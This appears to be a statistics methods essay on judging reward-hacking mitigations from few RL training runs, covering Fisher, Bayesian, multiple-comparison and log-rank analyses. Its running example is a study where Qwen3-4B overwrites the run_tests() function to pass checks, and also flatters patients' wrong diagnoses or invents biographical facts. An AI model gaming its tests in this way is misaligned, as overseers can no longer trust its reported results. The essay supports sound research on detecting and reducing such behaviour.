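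Compared with uniform priors, Altham's priors remove one hacked run from the baseline arm and one clean run from the mitigated arm. Adding those two runs to the data therefore makes Fisher's test match the uniform analysis. The uniform analysis of three hacked runs of five against zero of five gives the same probability as Fisher's test on four of six against zero of six, where 15 of 495 arrangements, or 1/33, are as favourable to the mitigation as that result. The two imaginary runs, which both favour the mitigation, lower the probability from 0.083 to 0.030. They would hardly matter with 500 runs per arm.

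The same two distributions appear in Fay and Hunsberger's *melded* confidence intervals, which use no priors. Their method combines a cautious distribution for each arm, taken from the limits of that arm's exact confidence interval. For this table the cautious distributions are Beta(3, 3) and Beta(1, 5), and the matching one-sided p-value is again Fisher's. So using Fisher's test amounts to interpreting the uncertainty in each arm in the way least favourable to the mitigation.

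Some Bayesians consider that much caution unnecessary. *What is the Bayesian counterpart to the so-called Fisher exact test?* (2009), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, recommends the simple comparison of two independent rates. It dismisses Fisher's test as "an exact solution to a problem you'll never see", because real experiments rarely fix both sets of totals. That criticism of the test is fair, but it does not show that independent uniform priors are right for ten training runs.

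### Priors that link the two arms

Howard thinks independent priors lead to conclusions that are too strong. For example, suppose someone wants to know whether English or Scottish cows are more often infected with a virus, and learns that 80% of English cows have it. With independent uniform priors, the probability that the Scottish rate is lower becomes 80% before anyone has tested a Scottish cow. Most people would expect the Scottish rate to be near 80% too, and would have little idea which rate was higher.

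After three of five baseline runs have hacked, and before any mitigated run has started, independent uniform priors already give a 57% probability that the mitigation lowers the rate. But the two arms share a model, a set of problems and a flaw in the reward, so if the baseline rate were 5%, most researchers would expect a low rate under the mitigation as well.

Howard's remedy is a prior on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Given the log-odds in one arm, the log-odds in the other has a normal distribution centred on the same value, with a standard deviation of 1 in the version he suggests as standard. This is not a strong belief. Someone who knew that one rate was 50% would still put the other anywhere from 12% to 88% with 95% confidence. Yet it makes a considerable difference to three of five against zero of five:

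| Prior | Probability of no reduction |
|---|---|
| Independent Beta(½, ½), known as Jeffreys priors | 0.015 |
| Independent uniform | 0.030 |
| Altham's priors, equivalent to Fisher's one-sided test | 0.083 |
| Howard's linked prior | 0.106 |

Howard's prior is even more conservative here than Fisher's test. He finds the same for other tiny tables, such as three of three against zero of three, where his prior gives 9.5% and Fisher's test gives 5%. In larger tables, his prior is usually less conservative than Fisher's test.

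Choosing a flat prior doesn't avoid the problem, because a prior can be flat on only one scale. Agresti and Hitchcock (2005) note that Fisher made this objection to the uniform prior in 1956. A prior flat on the log-odds scale is a natural alternative, but it fails when zero of five runs hack, because the posterior then puts all its weight on a hacking rate of zero. A linked prior seems more realistic for a mitigation study, and it suggests a probability closer to 0.9 than to 0.97. A paper that reports only 0.97 should at least state that it assumed independent rates.

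### Using a posterior threshold as a test

Suppose a team decides in advance to declare success whenever the posterior probability of a reduction is above 0.95. With five runs per arm and uniform priors, six results qualify: 3–0, 4–0, 5–0, 4–1, 5–1 and 5–2, where the first number counts the baseline runs that hacked and the second counts the mitigated runs that hacked. If the mitigation does nothing and every run has an even chance of hacking, 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten runs give one of these results, so the team would wrongly declare success 5.5% of the time. This error rate is highest when the chance of hacking is even, and it falls to 2.2% when the true rate is 20% in both arms.

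So the rule behaves much like a one-sided test at the 5% level and is easier to pass than any of the two-sided exact tests. For example, four of five against one of five passes with a posterior probability of 0.96, even though Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.21. Raising the threshold to 0.975 leaves only 4–0, 5–0 and 5–1, the same three results that pass Fisher's two-sided test at 5%.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian methods for evaluating finished language models, recommends the stricter rule of declaring a difference only when the two credible intervals do not overlap. Here the intervals overlap from 22% to 46%, so this result does not meet that condition.

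Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian analysis needs this kind of check. The summary of the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (January 2026), tells drug companies to specify their success criteria and priors in advance, and to examine how often the planned trial would reach correct conclusions, usually by simulation. It adds that the usual frequentist criteria may not suit a Bayesian trial. Some Bayesians would go further in rejecting those criteria. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the guidance because the first approach it proposes is to match a conventional false positive rate, and cites an example in which mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning causes serious problems.

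Although the posterior already accounts for the possibility of error, the false positive rate is worth checking because it shows what happens when the prior is wrong. If pairs of hacking rates came from independent uniform distributions, the mitigation would have lowered the rate in 32 of every 33 experiments that ended 3–0. But few laboratories test mitigations whose effects follow that pattern. Suppose one mitigation in ten cuts the hacking rate from 50% to 10% and the other nine do nothing. The 0.95 rule would pass 36% of the good mitigations and 5.5% of the useless ones. Since there are nine times as many useless ones, about 58% of the declared successes would be false.

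### The Bayes factor

The probability of 0.97 assumes that the two rates differ. Continuous independent priors give zero probability to exactly equal rates, so the calculation only compares a reduction with an increase. A single hacking rate of about 30% in both arms explains three hacking runs in one arm and none in the other much better than an increase does. A *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, takes this explanation into account.

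If each arm has its own rate with a uniform prior, every count from zero to five is equally likely in each arm. Each of the 36 possible results, including 3–0, then has probability 1/36. If both arms share one rate with a uniform prior, the probability of 3–0 is

10 ∫ x³(1 − x)⁷ dx = 10 × 3! × 7!/11! = 1/132

The Bayes factor in favour of separate rates is 132/36 = 11/3, or about 3.7. On a common scale, values from 1 to 3 are weak evidence, 3 to 10 moderate and above 10 strong.

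The factor is modest because the hypothesis of separate rates spreads its probability over all 36 results, including many that would have been surprising, such as 0–5. A shared rate of 30% gives 3–0 a probability of 2.2%, not far below the 2.8% that separate rates give it. If the analyst starts with even odds between the two hypotheses, the posterior probability that the mitigation lowers the rate is 32/42, or 76%, instead of 97%. The probability that it changes nothing is 9/42, and the probability that it raises the rate is 1/42. If the analyst rules out an increase from the start, the factor favoring a reduction over no change is 64/9, or 7.1, and the probability of a reduction is 88%.

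Whether an effect of exactly zero deserves such a large share of the prior depends on the mitigation. A penalty that fires on every other answer surely changes something, but a monitor has no effect if it never detects the hack or if a bug has disconnected it from the reward. Tiny effects are also much more common than effects of exactly zero, and five runs per arm are too few to distinguish the two.

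Bayes factors depend on the prior much more than posterior intervals do. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compared the factor above, which uses independent uniform priors, with one that uses a prior on the log-odds, similar to Howard's. In its reanalysis of 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the median factor in favour of no effect was 12.3 with the uniform priors and 4.8 with the log-odds prior. In a large aspirin trial, 26 of 11,034 people on placebo and 10 of 11,037 on aspirin had fatal heart attacks. The uniform priors gave a factor of almost 20 in favour of no effect, and the log-odds prior gave a factor of 5.4 in favour of an effect.

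The aspirin result arises because independent uniform priors imply large differences between the two rates, averaging 33 percentage points. When both rates are tiny, the actual difference is far smaller, so the hypothesis of no difference fits the data better by comparison. The log-odds prior puts more weight on small differences when the rates are near 0% or 100%. Dablander and colleagues recommend it as the default, partly because it also links the two arms. With their default settings, the Bayes factor for three of five against zero of five is only 1.7, which is weak evidence. With even prior odds, it leaves a 37% chance that the mitigation does nothing.

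### What the posterior adds for a decision

A laboratory may not care about a small reduction. If the mitigation slows training or makes the model less capable, it might be worth using only if it lowers the hacking rate by at least 30 percentage points. A posterior can give the probability of this directly:

P(p − q > 0.3) = ∫ [1 − (1.3 − x)⁶] × 60x³(1 − x)² dx = 0.73

where x runs from 0.3 to 1. The same quantity was 0.245 under the uniform priors, before any runs. If the analyst also allows an even prior chance of no effect, as in the Bayes factor calculation, it falls from 73% to 57%. The estimated reduction with uniform priors is 43 points, but its 95% credible interval runs from an increase of 2 points to a reduction of 80.

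Under the posterior, the next run with the mitigation has a 1/7 chance of hacking, compared with 4/7 for the next baseline run. If a hacked run wastes $100,000 of computing and staff time, the mitigation saves about $43,000 per run on average, and it pays for itself if it costs less than that. This calculation doesn't use a significance threshold, so a cheap mitigation can be worth adopting on weak evidence, and one that damages the model may not be worth adopting even if it clearly works.

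Even so, the probability that the next five mitigated runs all stay clean is only 6/11, or 55%. A second experiment could easily find one or two hacked runs in the mitigated arm without contradicting the first.

### Borrowing earlier baseline runs

Laboratories often have baseline runs left over from earlier experiments, which can be included in the prior. Suppose six of ten earlier runs hacked. Adding them to a uniform prior gives Beta(7, 5) for the baseline hacking rate, and the five new baseline runs update this to Beta(10, 7). The probability that the mitigation lowers the hacking rate rises from 97.0% to 98.8%. Even if unlimited baseline runs established a rate of 60%, this probability would rise only to 99.6%, because the mitigated arm would still have only five runs.

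The benefit is larger in planning than in this one result. The table shows how often the 0.95 rule would lead to a declaration of success, with and without the ten earlier runs:

| True hacking rates now | New runs only | With ten earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% baseline, 10% mitigated | 52% | 69% |
| 60% in both arms | 5% | 4% |
| 20% in both arms | 2% | 22% |

In the first two rows, the earlier runs reflect the present baseline well, so borrowing them makes a real effect easier to detect and slightly reduces false positives. In the last row, the baseline rate has dropped to 20% since the earlier runs. False positives then become ten times as common, because the old runs keep the estimated baseline so high that one hacked run in the baseline and none with the mitigation is enough to pass.

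A baseline can easily shift in this way. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training reduces hacking even without a monitor. A team that tested a monitor on an easy mix of problems but used a baseline from a harder mix would attribute the effect of the easier problems to the monitor. If 20% of runs on the easy mix hack without a monitor, five runs with a useless monitor will all be free of hacking about a third of the time. Comparing those five runs with the old baseline, in which six of ten runs hacked, would then give a 98% probability that the monitor works.

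A few runs can mislead even when they all use the same recipe. *LocusRL* (2026) tests interventions on agents that play Connect Four. In one comparison, the first three seeds showed an average win-rate deficit of 5.6 percentage points, all of it due to the first seed. Seven later seeds had an average deficit of 0.24 points, with individual results from −17 to +17. Pooling all ten seeds would have given a deficit of 1.8 points. *LocusRL* keeps the batches separate, so readers can see that the original finding did not recur.

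Medical regulators have thought about borrowing information from earlier data for longer than AI researchers have. The FDA summary asks companies to consider the quality and relevance of the earlier data, the design of the earlier studies, and whether the plan to use the data was made in advance. The agency also says in its *Guidance Recap Podcast* that a conventional false positive rate may not be an appropriate criterion when a trial borrows information. As the table above illustrates, an analysis that relies on old data about the baseline can't guarantee a low false positive rate for every possible baseline. Bowyer and colleagues avoid informative priors for a related reason. Such priors can give tighter intervals, but only an analyst who knows the true distribution of rates can get the full benefit.

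A common compromise is to count each earlier run as a fraction of a new one. At half weight, the six of ten become three of five, and the probability of a reduction is 98.3%. The weight is a judgement about how similar the old and new recipes are, so the analyst should choose it before seeing the new results. Reporting the analysis without the old runs also helps. If the mitigation looks effective only when they are included, a few more baseline runs under the current recipe would be more useful than debating the prior.

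## Ten runs per condition and many conditions: a study of coding hacks

Wong and colleagues did ten training runs per condition in a coding experiment where Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that tested its answers. The problems came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The interventions penalised or discarded answers that a monitor had flagged, or replaced hard problems with easier ones. The study took 670 runs, including some in two other settings, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with patients' wrong diagnoses or by filling biographies with invented facts. At 8 to 12 hours per run, that is roughly 5,400 to 8,000 hours of processor time.

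The main outcome in the coding experiment is the share of runs that hacked. An answer is a hack if it passes the model's own version of run_tests() but fails the real tests. An answer that overwrites run_tests() and also solves the problem is not a hack. A run counts as hacked if hacks outnumber correct answers or if the answers degenerate, meaning the model solves less than half as many problems as it did before training. Only 12 of the 670 runs degenerated, but 40% of runs in the condition with the heaviest penalties did, so the result there depends a lot on whether degenerate runs count as hacked.

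### Ten of ten against four of ten

Without any intervention, all ten runs hacked. In another condition, called screening, the researchers used the true labels to find every hack and dropped those answers from training, but four of the ten runs still hacked. Screening kept answers that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem, so training could still reinforce the overwriting.

| | Hacked | Did not hack | Runs |
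|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Screening with true labels | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Both arms | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Fisher's test is easiest to do on the six clean runs. If screening does nothing, all 38,760 ways of choosing six clean runs from the 20 are equally likely. In 210 of them, all six are in the screened arm, so the one-sided p-value is 210/38,760, or 0.0054, and the two-sided p-value is 0.011. The two-sided mid-p value is 0.0054, and Boschloo's test gives about 0.0035. Unlike three of five against zero of five, this result is significant on all of these tests.

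The arms used the same ten seeds, so a matched analysis is also possible. Six seeds hacked without screening but not with it, and none did the reverse, so the matched p-value is 2 × (½)⁶, or 0.031. This is still below 0.05 but nearly three times the p-value from Fisher's test. Matching helps when some seeds are more prone to hacking than others. Every baseline run hacked, so the baseline arm can't show whether the seeds differ in this way.

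Wong and colleagues present this result mainly as showing that screening did surprisingly badly. A single hacked run is enough to refute the claim that removing every labelled hack prevents hacking, without any comparison with the baseline. The p-value of 0.011 is about whether screening helps at all. It probably does, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The exact 95% interval for the hacking rate is 12% to 74% with screening and 69% to 100% without it.

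### What three or five runs could have missed

Wong and colleagues published a preliminary version in December 2025, with three runs of 200 steps per condition instead of ten runs of 400. Screening with true labels looked successful because the trained models hacked only 0.9% of the time on average. If 40% of screened runs eventually hack, there is a 22% chance that three runs will all stay clean, so luck could easily explain the difference between the two versions' results. With five runs, the chance would still have been 8%. The shorter training could also explain the difference, because some of the later runs may have started hacking only after step 200.

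More runs per arm also make it easier to show that screening helps. Suppose every baseline run hacks and each screened run has a 40% chance of hacking. Fisher's two-sided test would be significant about a third of the time with five runs per arm and 83% of the time with ten.

The preliminary version also compared monitors using only three runs each. The model hacked in one of three runs when the penalty came from labels that were 90% accurate. It hacked in none of three when the penalty came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. Fisher's two-sided p-value for this difference is 1, so the runs are not evidence that the probe worked better, and they don't support the suggestion that it might be detecting early signs of hacking. In the later study, with ten runs per condition, artificially degraded labels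 did at least as well as the realistic monitors. This isn't a strict replication, because the probes in the two versions had different training data.

The preliminary version did report significance tests. They averaged the scores from the three runs and compared the averages problem by problem. This made the problem the unit of analysis instead of the run, so the results apply to those particular models and not to the training recipes. According to the write-up, looking at a single run would often have led to wrong conclusions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper, lists variability across training runs among the main difficulties. Cost is the obvious reason for stopping at three runs. In a request for funding, *Mitigating Reward Hacking through RL Training Interventions*, Wong put the computing bill for the preliminary work at $7,909.

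### Many mitigations, one baseline

A study with dozens of conditions will probably contain some that look effective by luck. If 20 useless mitigations each have a 5% chance of passing a test, and the tests are independent, at least one will pass 64% of the time. With ten runs per condition, the false positive rate of Fisher's test is at most 1.3%, which lowers the 64% to at most 23%. That is still too high if only the one success gets reported.

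The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, each p-value has to be below 0.01 instead of 0.05, and the screening result, at 0.0108, narrowly fails. Multiplying the p-value by five is equivalent and gives 0.054. The table shows how many comparisons each possible result could survive when all ten baseline runs hack:

| Hacked in mitigated arm | Fisher's two-sided p | Most comparisons it survives |
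|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.00001 | 4,618 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.0001 | 419 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.0007 | 69 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.011 | 4 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.033 | 1 |

Ten runs per arm are therefore enough for a very effective mitigation to stand out even among dozens. Five runs per arm are too few, because the smallest p-value they can give is 0.008, so no result could pass correction for seven or more comparisons. The choice of test also matters. Boschloo's p-value of 0.0035 becomes 0.018 after correction for five comparisons, which is comfortably significant.

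*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improved on Bonferroni without weakening its control of false positives. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons. If it is below that threshold, the analyst compares the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), then the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on until one is above its threshold. That p-value and all larger ones are not significant.

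Suppose five mitigations end with one, two, three, four and nine hacked runs out of ten, against ten of ten in the baseline. Under Holm's method, the first three pass easily. The fourth has a p-value of 0.011 and also passes, because its threshold is 0.05/2, or 0.025. It would have failed under Bonferroni. It would also have failed under Holm's method if the other four mitigations had each ended with seven or more hacked runs, because 0.011 would then have been the smallest p-value and faced the strictest threshold.

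The result for one mitigation can depend on how well the others did because only useless mitigations can produce false positives. Suppose u of the m mitigations are useless. When the procedure first reaches one of them, it can have passed at most m − u others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/u. The chance that any of the u useless mitigations has a p-value that low is at most 5%. Holm concluded that people should always use this method instead of Bonferroni. In one of Holm's examples, with ten hypotheses, switching raises the chance of detecting both of two moderate effects from 44% to 57%.

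Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suggest that researchers neglected Holm's method because he described it as a series of rejections instead of as p-values. To get adjusted p-values, researchers can multiply the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, then raise any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. In the example with one, two, three, four and nine hacked runs, the adjusted p-value for four hacked runs is 0.022.

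### Whether to correct at all

Medical statisticians disagree about when a trial with several treatments and one control group needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that it depends on what is being claimed. If a company tests several doses of a drug and would declare the drug effective if any dose worked, it has several chances to be wrong about one claim, so it should correct. If the treatments are distinct, they see no more need for a correction than if each had been tested in its own trial. The *New England Journal of Medicine* requires a correction in both cases. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, a review of 97 British trials, found that 34 had allowed for multiple comparisons when choosing their sample size,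 most of them with Bonferroni.

By this standard, a team that tries one monitor at nine combinations of threshold and penalty, and concludes that monitoring works because one combination did, should correct for nine comparisons. A monitor and an easier set of problems are different enough that each could have its own test. That seems reasonable if the paper reports every condition. If it highlights only the best one, the correction should cover all the conditions the team tried, however distinct, because any of them could have been the one highlighted.

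Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, propose controlling the *false discovery rate* as a compromise. This is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, whereas Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive. To control the false discovery rate at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no higher than 0.05 × k/m, and declares the k smallest significant. Suppose two of five mitigations end with four hacked runs out of ten, each with a p-value of 0.011, and the other three do nothing. Neither result is significant under Holm's method, because the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01, but both are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the second only has to be below 0.02. This suits a laboratory that is screening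 many ideas and will retest the promising ones, since a false lead would only mean some extra runs.

Wong and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg and Bonferroni corrections to their analysis of the text of hacking answers, but not to the shares of hacked runs. Of 70 tests on text features, 37 had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about 3.5. All 37 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and 26 remained significant after Bonferroni. Neither correction accounts for the dependence between rollouts from the same run.

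For the screening result, the other arms are more informative than any correction based only on the number of comparisons, because they provide evidence about the true baseline rate of hacking. If that rate were 70%, which ten hacked runs out of ten can barely rule out, a useless mitigation would end with four or fewer hacked runs about 5% of the time. At a true rate of 90%, the chance is about one in 7,000. Wong and colleagues found that light penalties did not reduce hacking, which suggests that the true rate is near the top of its range.

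### Why a shared baseline ties the comparisons together

Testing five mitigations against one shared baseline takes 60 runs at ten per condition, compared with 100 if each mitigation had its own baseline. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* describes this saving as a main advantage of sharing a control group. However, if the baseline runs are unrepresentative by chance, this affects every comparison.

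Suppose 70% of runs hack in every arm, so all five mitigations are useless. If seven of the ten baseline runs hack, which is the typical result, a mitigated arm can reach significance only with one hacked run or none, which almost never happens. But about 3% of the time all ten baseline runs hack. A mitigated arm can then reach significance with as many as five hacked runs, so each useless mitigation has a 15% chance of passing. Most false positives in favour of a mitigation come from these rare baselines, and they tend to occur together because all five arms are compared with the same baseline. The chance that two or more mitigations pass is about 14 times higher than it would be with separate baselines, although the chance that at least one passes is slightly lower, at 2.4% instead of 2.9%. Three mitigations that all beat the same ten baseline runs are therefore weaker evidence than three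 independent successes.

The correlation is easy to derive. Each comparison is the baseline's hacking rate minus a mitigated arm's rate. If the runs in every arm have variance σ², with n₀ runs in the baseline and n in each mitigated arm, each difference has variance σ²/n₀ + σ²/n. Two differences share only the baseline, so their covariance is σ²/n₀. Dividing one by the other gives

correlation = n/(n + n₀)

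With arms of equal size this is 0.5, the value that Wason and Robertson use in their simulations.

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when the comparisons are correlated, but they are stricter than necessary. *Dunnett's test* accounts for the correlation and is usually modestly less strict. In Holm's example of nine treatments and a control with four observations each, the largest test statistic has to exceed 2.54 under Dunnett's test and 2.71 under Bonferroni. Dunnett's test assumes normally distributed measurements, so it is poorly suited to counts of hacked runs, and Holm's method with exact p-values is more practical.

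A larger baseline arm reduces both the correlation and the noise. For k mitigations and a fixed total number of runs, the variance of each comparison is lowest when the baseline has √k times as many runs as each mitigated arm. With 60 runs and five mitigations, the best split is roughly 20 baseline runs and eight of each mitigation, which lowers the variance by an eighth compared with ten runs everywhere. This assumes that all arms are equally variable. When nearly every baseline run hacks, as in this study, the baseline contributes little noise, and the extra runs would be more useful in the mitigated arms.

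### Testing a trend over graded conditions

When the conditions form a scale, such as penalties of increasing weight, a single test of the trend can replace many comparisons with the baseline. It can also find an effect when every arm is too small to show one alone. Imagine a baseline and four increasing penalty weights, with three runs each:

| Penalty weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
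| Hacked runs of 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The clearest pair of arms, three of three against zero of three, has a two-sided Fisher p-value of 0.10. The *Cochran–Armitage* test uses the whole table. It scores each run by its penalty weight and checks whether the clean runs have unusually high scores. The six clean runs have weights of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 20. Only ten of the 5,005 ways to choose six runs out of 15 give a total of 20 or more, so the exact one-sided p-value is 10/5,005, or 0.002, and the two-sided value is 0.004. The 15 runs together provide good evidence that heavier penalties reduce hacking, even though no pair of arms does.

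The test requires the analyst to set the order and scores of the conditions before seeing the results, because almost any set of counts would form a trend if the analyst could arrange the conditions afterward. The test can also miss an effect that reverses, such as a penalty that reduces hacking at moderate weight but increases it at high weight.

Wong and colleagues used a correlation for a similar purpose. They varied how the monitor's output entered the reward, how heavy the penalty was and how readily the monitor flagged an answer. They scored each configuration by the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward, measured over the first 20 steps. Hacking had not yet emerged by then, so it could not affect the measurement. Configurations with higher scores tended to have a lower share of hacked runs (correlation −0.65, p < 0.05).

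This analysis treats each configuration of about ten runs as one point, so it doesn't repeat the mistake of counting rollouts. A correlation of −0.65 needs at least ten points to be significant at that level, which implies about a hundred runs or more. The analysis is also a single test, which avoids most of the multiplicity problem. The share of hacked runs in each configuration has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, and such noise usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The degenerated runs probably have a similar effect, because they count as hacked and were most common under the heaviest penalties.

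Pooling the configurations assumes that they differ in no relevant way except penalty strength, which is doubtful here. Some configurations used a probe as the monitor and others used a language model as a judge. The judges' penalty strengths all lay between 0 and 0.15, so every configuration above 0.15 used a probe. If probes prevented hacking better than judges for a reason unrelated to penalty strength, the pooled data would show a negative correlation between penalty strength and hacking even if penalty strength made no difference within either group. Computing the trend separately for probes and judges, then combining the two estimates, would remove this problem.

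The configurations are also not independent, because many use the same probe or judge with a different threshold or weight. A quirk of one probe could therefore shape much of the trend. The correlation is reasonable evidence that stronger penalties helped with these monitors. The study would need more monitors, rather than more runs with the same ones, to show that stronger penalties help with monitors in general.

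## Onset times: easier against harder training problems

Wong and colleagues also tested whether easier training problems reduce reward hacking. Their standard coding set has 992 hard problems, on which Qwen3-4B starts with a success rate of about 20%. They built an easy set of the same size, on which it starts at 49%, and trained ten runs on each set without a monitor. Reward hacking appeared in all ten runs on the hard problems and in six of the ten on the easy ones. If difficulty made no difference, the chance that all four runs without hacking would be in the easy group is 210 in 4,845, or 4.3%. Fisher's exact test also counts the equally extreme opposite split, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.087.

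Hacking also began an average of about 70 steps later on the easy problems, a difference for which Wong and colleagues report p < 0.001. These onset times look like strong evidence that easier problems help, although the counts alone are weak evidence.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* supports the same conclusion. It compared hard and easy maths problems in 12 pairs of runs, with the same judge and starting model within each pair. In seven pairs the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. The matched p-value is 2 × (½)⁷, or 0.016. The evidence is a little weaker than the p-value suggests, because the 12 pairs share three starting models and the hard and easy problems come from different sources.

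### What the 70 steps could mean

Wong and colleagues do not say which test produced their p-value, which runs it covers, or how it treats runs that never hacked. Their graph of onsets includes unmonitored runs, runs with a probe, and runs with a judge, so the test may pool all three.

A test on the unmonitored runs alone could give such a low p-value, but only if the onset times in the two arms barely overlapped. Suppose the test dropped the four clean runs and ranked the other 16 by onset. There are 8,008 ways to choose which six of the 16 onsets belong to the easy arm. For an exact two-sided p-value below 0.001, an easy run could have hacked before a hard one in at most two of the 60 possible pairs. A t-test would allow more overlap, and including the monitored runs would also make a low p-value easier to reach.

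Pooling runs across monitors could bias the comparison if monitors also affect onset times. Fewer runs hack on easy problems, so the easy runs that do hack might include a different mix of monitored and unmonitored runs than the hard ones. Comparing easy with hard runs within each monitor condition, then combining the results, would avoid this.

The treatment of clean runs matters even more. Dropping them leaves only the runs that hacked before training ended, which probably makes the delay look too short. Counting them as if they had hacked at the last step, 400, adds an artificial delay. If hard runs began hacking at step m on average, and six of the ten easy runs hacked just as early, counting the other four at step 400 would still raise the easy arm's average by 0.4 × (400 − m) steps. With m at 225, that would account for all 70 steps.

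The definition of hacking could also contribute to the difference in onset times. A model counts as hacking only when its hacks outnumber its correct answers, so a model that solves half its problems has to hack more often to qualify than one that solves a fifth. Even if hacking grew at the same pace in both arms, the easy arm would have later onsets. The effect is small if hacking takes over within a few steps, as it often does, and larger if it spreads gradually.

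Other studies define onset differently. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* evaluates the model every ten steps and requires exploitation to be at least five percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive evaluations. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines onset as the first step at which two smoothed signals both pass their thresholds. The signals are the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, and the amount of shortcut behaviour. It repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance and takes the most common onset step, which makes the result less dependent on any single threshold. Five of its authors also checked the onsets without seeing the method's results.

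### Runs that never hacked

A run that has shown no reward hacking by step 400 is censored, meaning its onset comes after step 400, if it comes at all. Medical trials have the same problem because some patients are still alive when the trial ends.

A common shortcut is to record the last step as the onset. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) does this when evaluating a simulator that predicts onsets. The shortcut is convenient for scoring predictions, but it makes a comparison between two arms depend on when training stopped.

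Suppose that three of five baseline runs begin hacking at steps 90, 110 and 150. The other two baseline runs and all five mitigated runs are clean when training ends at step 200. If the clean runs count as 200, the average onset is 150 in the baseline arm and 200 in the mitigated arm, a delay of 50 steps. If the laboratory then trains the clean runs to step 400 and none hacks, the averages become 230 and 400, a delay of 170 steps. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.058 at step 200 and 0.041 at step 400. The longer training shows that the clean runs stay clean well past step 200, but it adds no evidence about which arm hacks more, because the two clean baseline runs lasted just as long as the mitigated ones.

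Median onset times are less sensitive to the stopping point as long as most runs hack. If most runs stay clean, the median is the last step, so a recipe with 60% clean runs looks the same as one in which no run hacks.

### The log-rank test, step by step

The *log-rank test* uses onset times without requiring made-up ones for the clean runs. Nathan Mantel proposed it in 1966 for survival data. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (Peto, Pike and colleagues, 1977) explains it for doctors without statistical training.

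The test uses only the steps where a run starts hacking, and at each one calculates the probability that the run came from each arm. If the mitigation does nothing, every run that is still training and hasn't yet hacked is equally likely to be next. If *a* of these runs are in the baseline arm and *b* are in the mitigated arm, the next onset is in the baseline arm with probability *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is also the *expected* number of baseline onsets at that step. The actual number is either 0 or 1, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) = *ab*/(*a* + *b*)².

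For the example with onsets at steps 90, 110 and 150, the calculation is:

| Onset | Clean baseline runs | Clean mitigated runs | Expected in baseline | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 110 | 4 | 5 | 0.444 | 0.247 |
| 150 | 3 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.234 |
| Total | | | 1.319 | 0.731 |

The baseline arm had three onsets, 1.681 more than expected. Squaring this difference and dividing by the variance gives 2.824/0.731, or 3.86. If the mitigation did nothing and there were many onsets, this statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.86 with probability 0.049. The result is just significant by this test, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.167 for the same runs.

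If several runs begin hacking at the same step, which is common when researchers evaluate only every ten steps, the variance formula changes slightly. Peto and colleagues give the variance as p(1 − p)ab/(a + b − 1), where p is the share of all runs at risk that stay clean at that step. With a single onset, this reduces to the formula above.

They also recommend a simpler version for hand calculation, which skips the variance. It divides the squared difference by the expected number in each arm and adds the two results. Here the result is 2.824/1.319 + 2.824/1.681, or 3.82, with a p-value of 0.051. A third version subtracts one half from the difference before squaring it, because the number of onsets is always whole. This *continuity correction* lowers the statistic to 1.91 and raises the p-value to 0.167. All three versions are accepted, but their p-values are 0.049, 0.051 and 0.167, so the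 data are too sparse for the approximation they rely on.

### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* avoids the approximation. It keeps the ten outcomes fixed, labels five of the runs as the baseline in each of the 252 possible ways, and recalculates the difference between observed and expected onsets each time. If the mitigation does nothing, all 252 labellings are equally likely.

The difference is largest when all three hacked runs are in the same arm. They are all in the baseline arm in 21 of the 252 relabellings, because there are 21 ways to choose that arm's other two runs from the seven clean ones, and all in the mitigated arm in another 21. The two-sided p-value is therefore 42/252, or 0.167, the same value Fisher's exact test gives.

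Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives the chance that all three onsets fall in the baseline arm. It is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 1/12, which is also Fisher's one-sided p-value. The calculation doesn't use the exact steps, so onsets at 20, 21 and 22 would give the same result as onsets at 197, 198 and 199. Timing adds no information beyond the counts when only one arm has any hacked runs and every clean run has trained at least as long as the last onset.

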